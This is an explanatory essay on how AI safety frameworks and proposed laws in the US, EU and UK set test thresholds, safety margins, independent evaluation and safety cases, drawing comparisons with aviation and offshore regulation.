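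In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in a model's "effective compute", the computing used for training, adjusted for better methods. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, meaning that a model that only just triggered a warning should need six times the effective compute to become dangerous, which would give the company time to test again before then. Anthropic dropped this margin when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with early-warning tests to cover the gap in between.

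Effective compute has a true zero, so it makes sense to multiply it. But like the tiers in the EU's Code, it describes the model, not the pressure on it. It is also a poor guide to risk after training ends, since a model can gain abilities from new tools or more time to reason.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposed grading companies' frameworks from A to F in September 2024. It listed safety margins and stress tests among the signs of a robust framework, but did not specify a size for the margin. Anderljung then became a vice-chair of one of the working groups that wrote the EU's Code, which commits its signatories to a margin but does not specify its size either.

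### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

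SB 53 requires a company to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets the company choose them. A company could include a numerical test level, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to stay vague. It is easier to show that safeguards failed to withstand a promised 3,000 hours of attack than to show that they weren't "robust", because the company can argue about what that word means.

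The Carnegie report defends this approach as a way out of a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but the public may come to harm if they wait. Disclosures and incident reports can supply the evidence for later rules. A regulator would also need them to estimate the worst pressure on a system, just as the gust rules drew on data from NACA's flight recorders.

Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much the government would decide and test for itself:

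| Proposal | Requirement for a model | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Meet the government's safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |

The SAFE AI Act leaves the most room for a numerical test level. The government would write the standards, its own evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally or released it, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release. The regulator could also hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models. A limit on computing power, for example, would need a number. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI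 Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself. She calls the proposal a floor for state laws, so a state could set a higher level.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the pace of Anthropic's last two Fable releases, seven or eight more versions would come out before the first standard applied.

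The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, could make approval conditional on passing a test at a stated level. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the weakest basis for such a requirement, because a verifier without a binding standard can check only whether a company keeps its promises.

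An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have had licensed organisations audit whether large developers complied with its transparency requirements, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A company could pass such an audit with an accurate report about a weak system, because the audit would check paperwork rather than strength. However, the draft also defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, and such a definition could contain a number. By July, the first version of the FRONTIER Act called for risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

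Any of these regulators would also need money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that would run much of this work, had a budget of $15 million a year when Rep. Trahan's office (2026) proposed raising it to $100 million. Three billion cheap automated runs would cost $30 million, twice the $15 million budget. A regulator with $15 million a year would have to let developers pay for most of the testing, as aviation authorities do, and spend its own money on checking the developers' work.

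### Britain's missing thresholds

Britain has expertise in testing AI systems, but no law there requires developers to have their systems tested. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the government's AI Security Institute a world leader. But the institute isn't a regulator, and it can see models before release only if companies cooperate.

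The committee lists ten gaps in the British system. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others include the lack of independent verification, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop a model. If Parliament filled these gaps, a British regulator could set a test level, get access to the model and act on the result. The committee says the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. Scientists can estimate how often a refund agent or a weapons filter will fail, but they have no special authority to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

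*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. It bases this approach on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

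Biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4, are also an ordinal scale. Each number stands for a list of precautions, such as sealed suits and filtered air. Hazard levels for AI would work the same way, so a regulator could use them to choose which multiple to apply but not to calculate it. A model at a low level might need only the lower test, while one at a high level would need both tests and a second safeguard.

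### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have given outside evaluators access before any law required it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to examiners who work permanently inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

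People inside a company can check things that a visiting tester can't. They may see failed tests that were left out of public reports, find out whether the developer trained a model on the test questions, and compare the system that passed with the one customers use. At Boeing, insiders could have compared the assumption that pilots would respond to a 737 MAX flight-control malfunction within four seconds with a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten.

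Neither arrangement gives the evaluators a test level that the company must meet, and an evaluator who finds a serious weakness can publish it but can't stop a release. The companies also chose these evaluators and could end the agreements. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That makes outside review harder to avoid, but a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, which a bank can't do with its government examiner.

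### Why a regulator might prescribe the levels

When the A380's wing narrowly failed its load test, Airbus had to reinforce it because the authorities had fixed the factor of safety at 1.5. If Airbus had set its own factor, it could have chosen 1.4 and declared the test a success. An AI developer that sets its own test levels faces the same temptation to lower them, and the temptation is strongest just after a failed test, when a product launch depends on the result.

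A common level also protects careful companies. If one developer tests its filters for 3,000 hours and delays a release by two months, a rival that tests for 300 hours can take its customers. With a prescribed minimum, neither gains by testing less. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked for binding government standards. They argue that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself, which supports their case for outside control of the tests as well.

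The weakness of prescribed levels is that the regulator has to know what to prescribe. Aviation authorities had decades of flight records and an accepted unit of measurement, while an AI regulator would have to choose among several imperfect units. If it chose badly, developers would spend their money on passing the wrong test and might neglect other kinds of attack.

### Safety cases

A regulator could instead ask each developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have required one for each offshore oil platform since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

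Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a strict form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. The developer starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. The developer must also look for "defeaters", reasons why a step could be wrong, and either answer them or change the system. The argument is good enough when the developer and its critics can think of no further doubt that would change the decision.

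For the refund agent, the main claim might be that a shop will lose at most 500 pounds a year to fraudulent refunds. The payment system pays no account more than 50 pounds a year, and the shop's identity checks let through at most ten false accounts, which together give the 500-pound limit. The evidence would be tests of the payment limit and records of the identity checks. A critic might object that a fraudster could take over genuine customers' accounts. The shop would then have to show that it can prevent this, or raise its estimate of the loss.

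This argument does not depend on how many times a fraudster tries, so the shop needs neither a unit of pressure nor a forecast of the worst attacker. The argument can also include a safeguard that a standard test would not cover. A developer could make such an argument for a new kind of system before any regulator had written a rule for it. These advantages are considerable while the units for AI remain unsettled.

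But the developer still has to justify the figure of ten false accounts, and readers can miss a bad estimate in a persuasive document. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. He concluded that the work had become a paperwork exercise. A regulator also needs skilled people to read each case, and cases with different arguments are hard to compare.

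A regulator could prescribe a minimum test where a reasonable unit exists, such as a number of operations for one class of attack, and require the result as evidence in a wider safety case. The FAA adopted section 25.302 after years of setting special conditions for individual aeroplanes. An AI regulator could similarly begin with individual cases and prescribe further levels once the same test had been used in many cases and real use had shown that it had predictive value.

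### How aviation authorities treat machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can understand a neural network well enough to rely on it for a critical task. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they recommend surrounding the network with simpler, conventional parts that can be checked thoroughly and can override it. They admit that this is difficult when those parts also need AI to detect what is around them, as in a self-driving car that has to recognise other vehicles.

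Aviation authorities have also been cautious, and they have not copied their own strength rule for AI. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, a concept paper, covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and leaves more independent systems for later. The developer first defines the operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The developer must then show that the training and test data cover that range, and must monitor the system's inputs in use.

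For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the domain might include daylight, a visibility of at least five kilometres and runways of a certain width. The developer would test all of these, including difficult combinations such as low sun on a wet runway. If the aeroplane flies into thicker fog, the system should detect this and hand over to the pilot. The domain resembles the flight envelope, but there is no equivalent of ultimate load, because the developer doesn't have to show that the network would still find the runway in fog 1.5 times as thick.

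The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning while in use. A manufacturer can test the first kind as a fixed design, but the second kind may change after it passes its tests. The FAA therefore plans to move gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.
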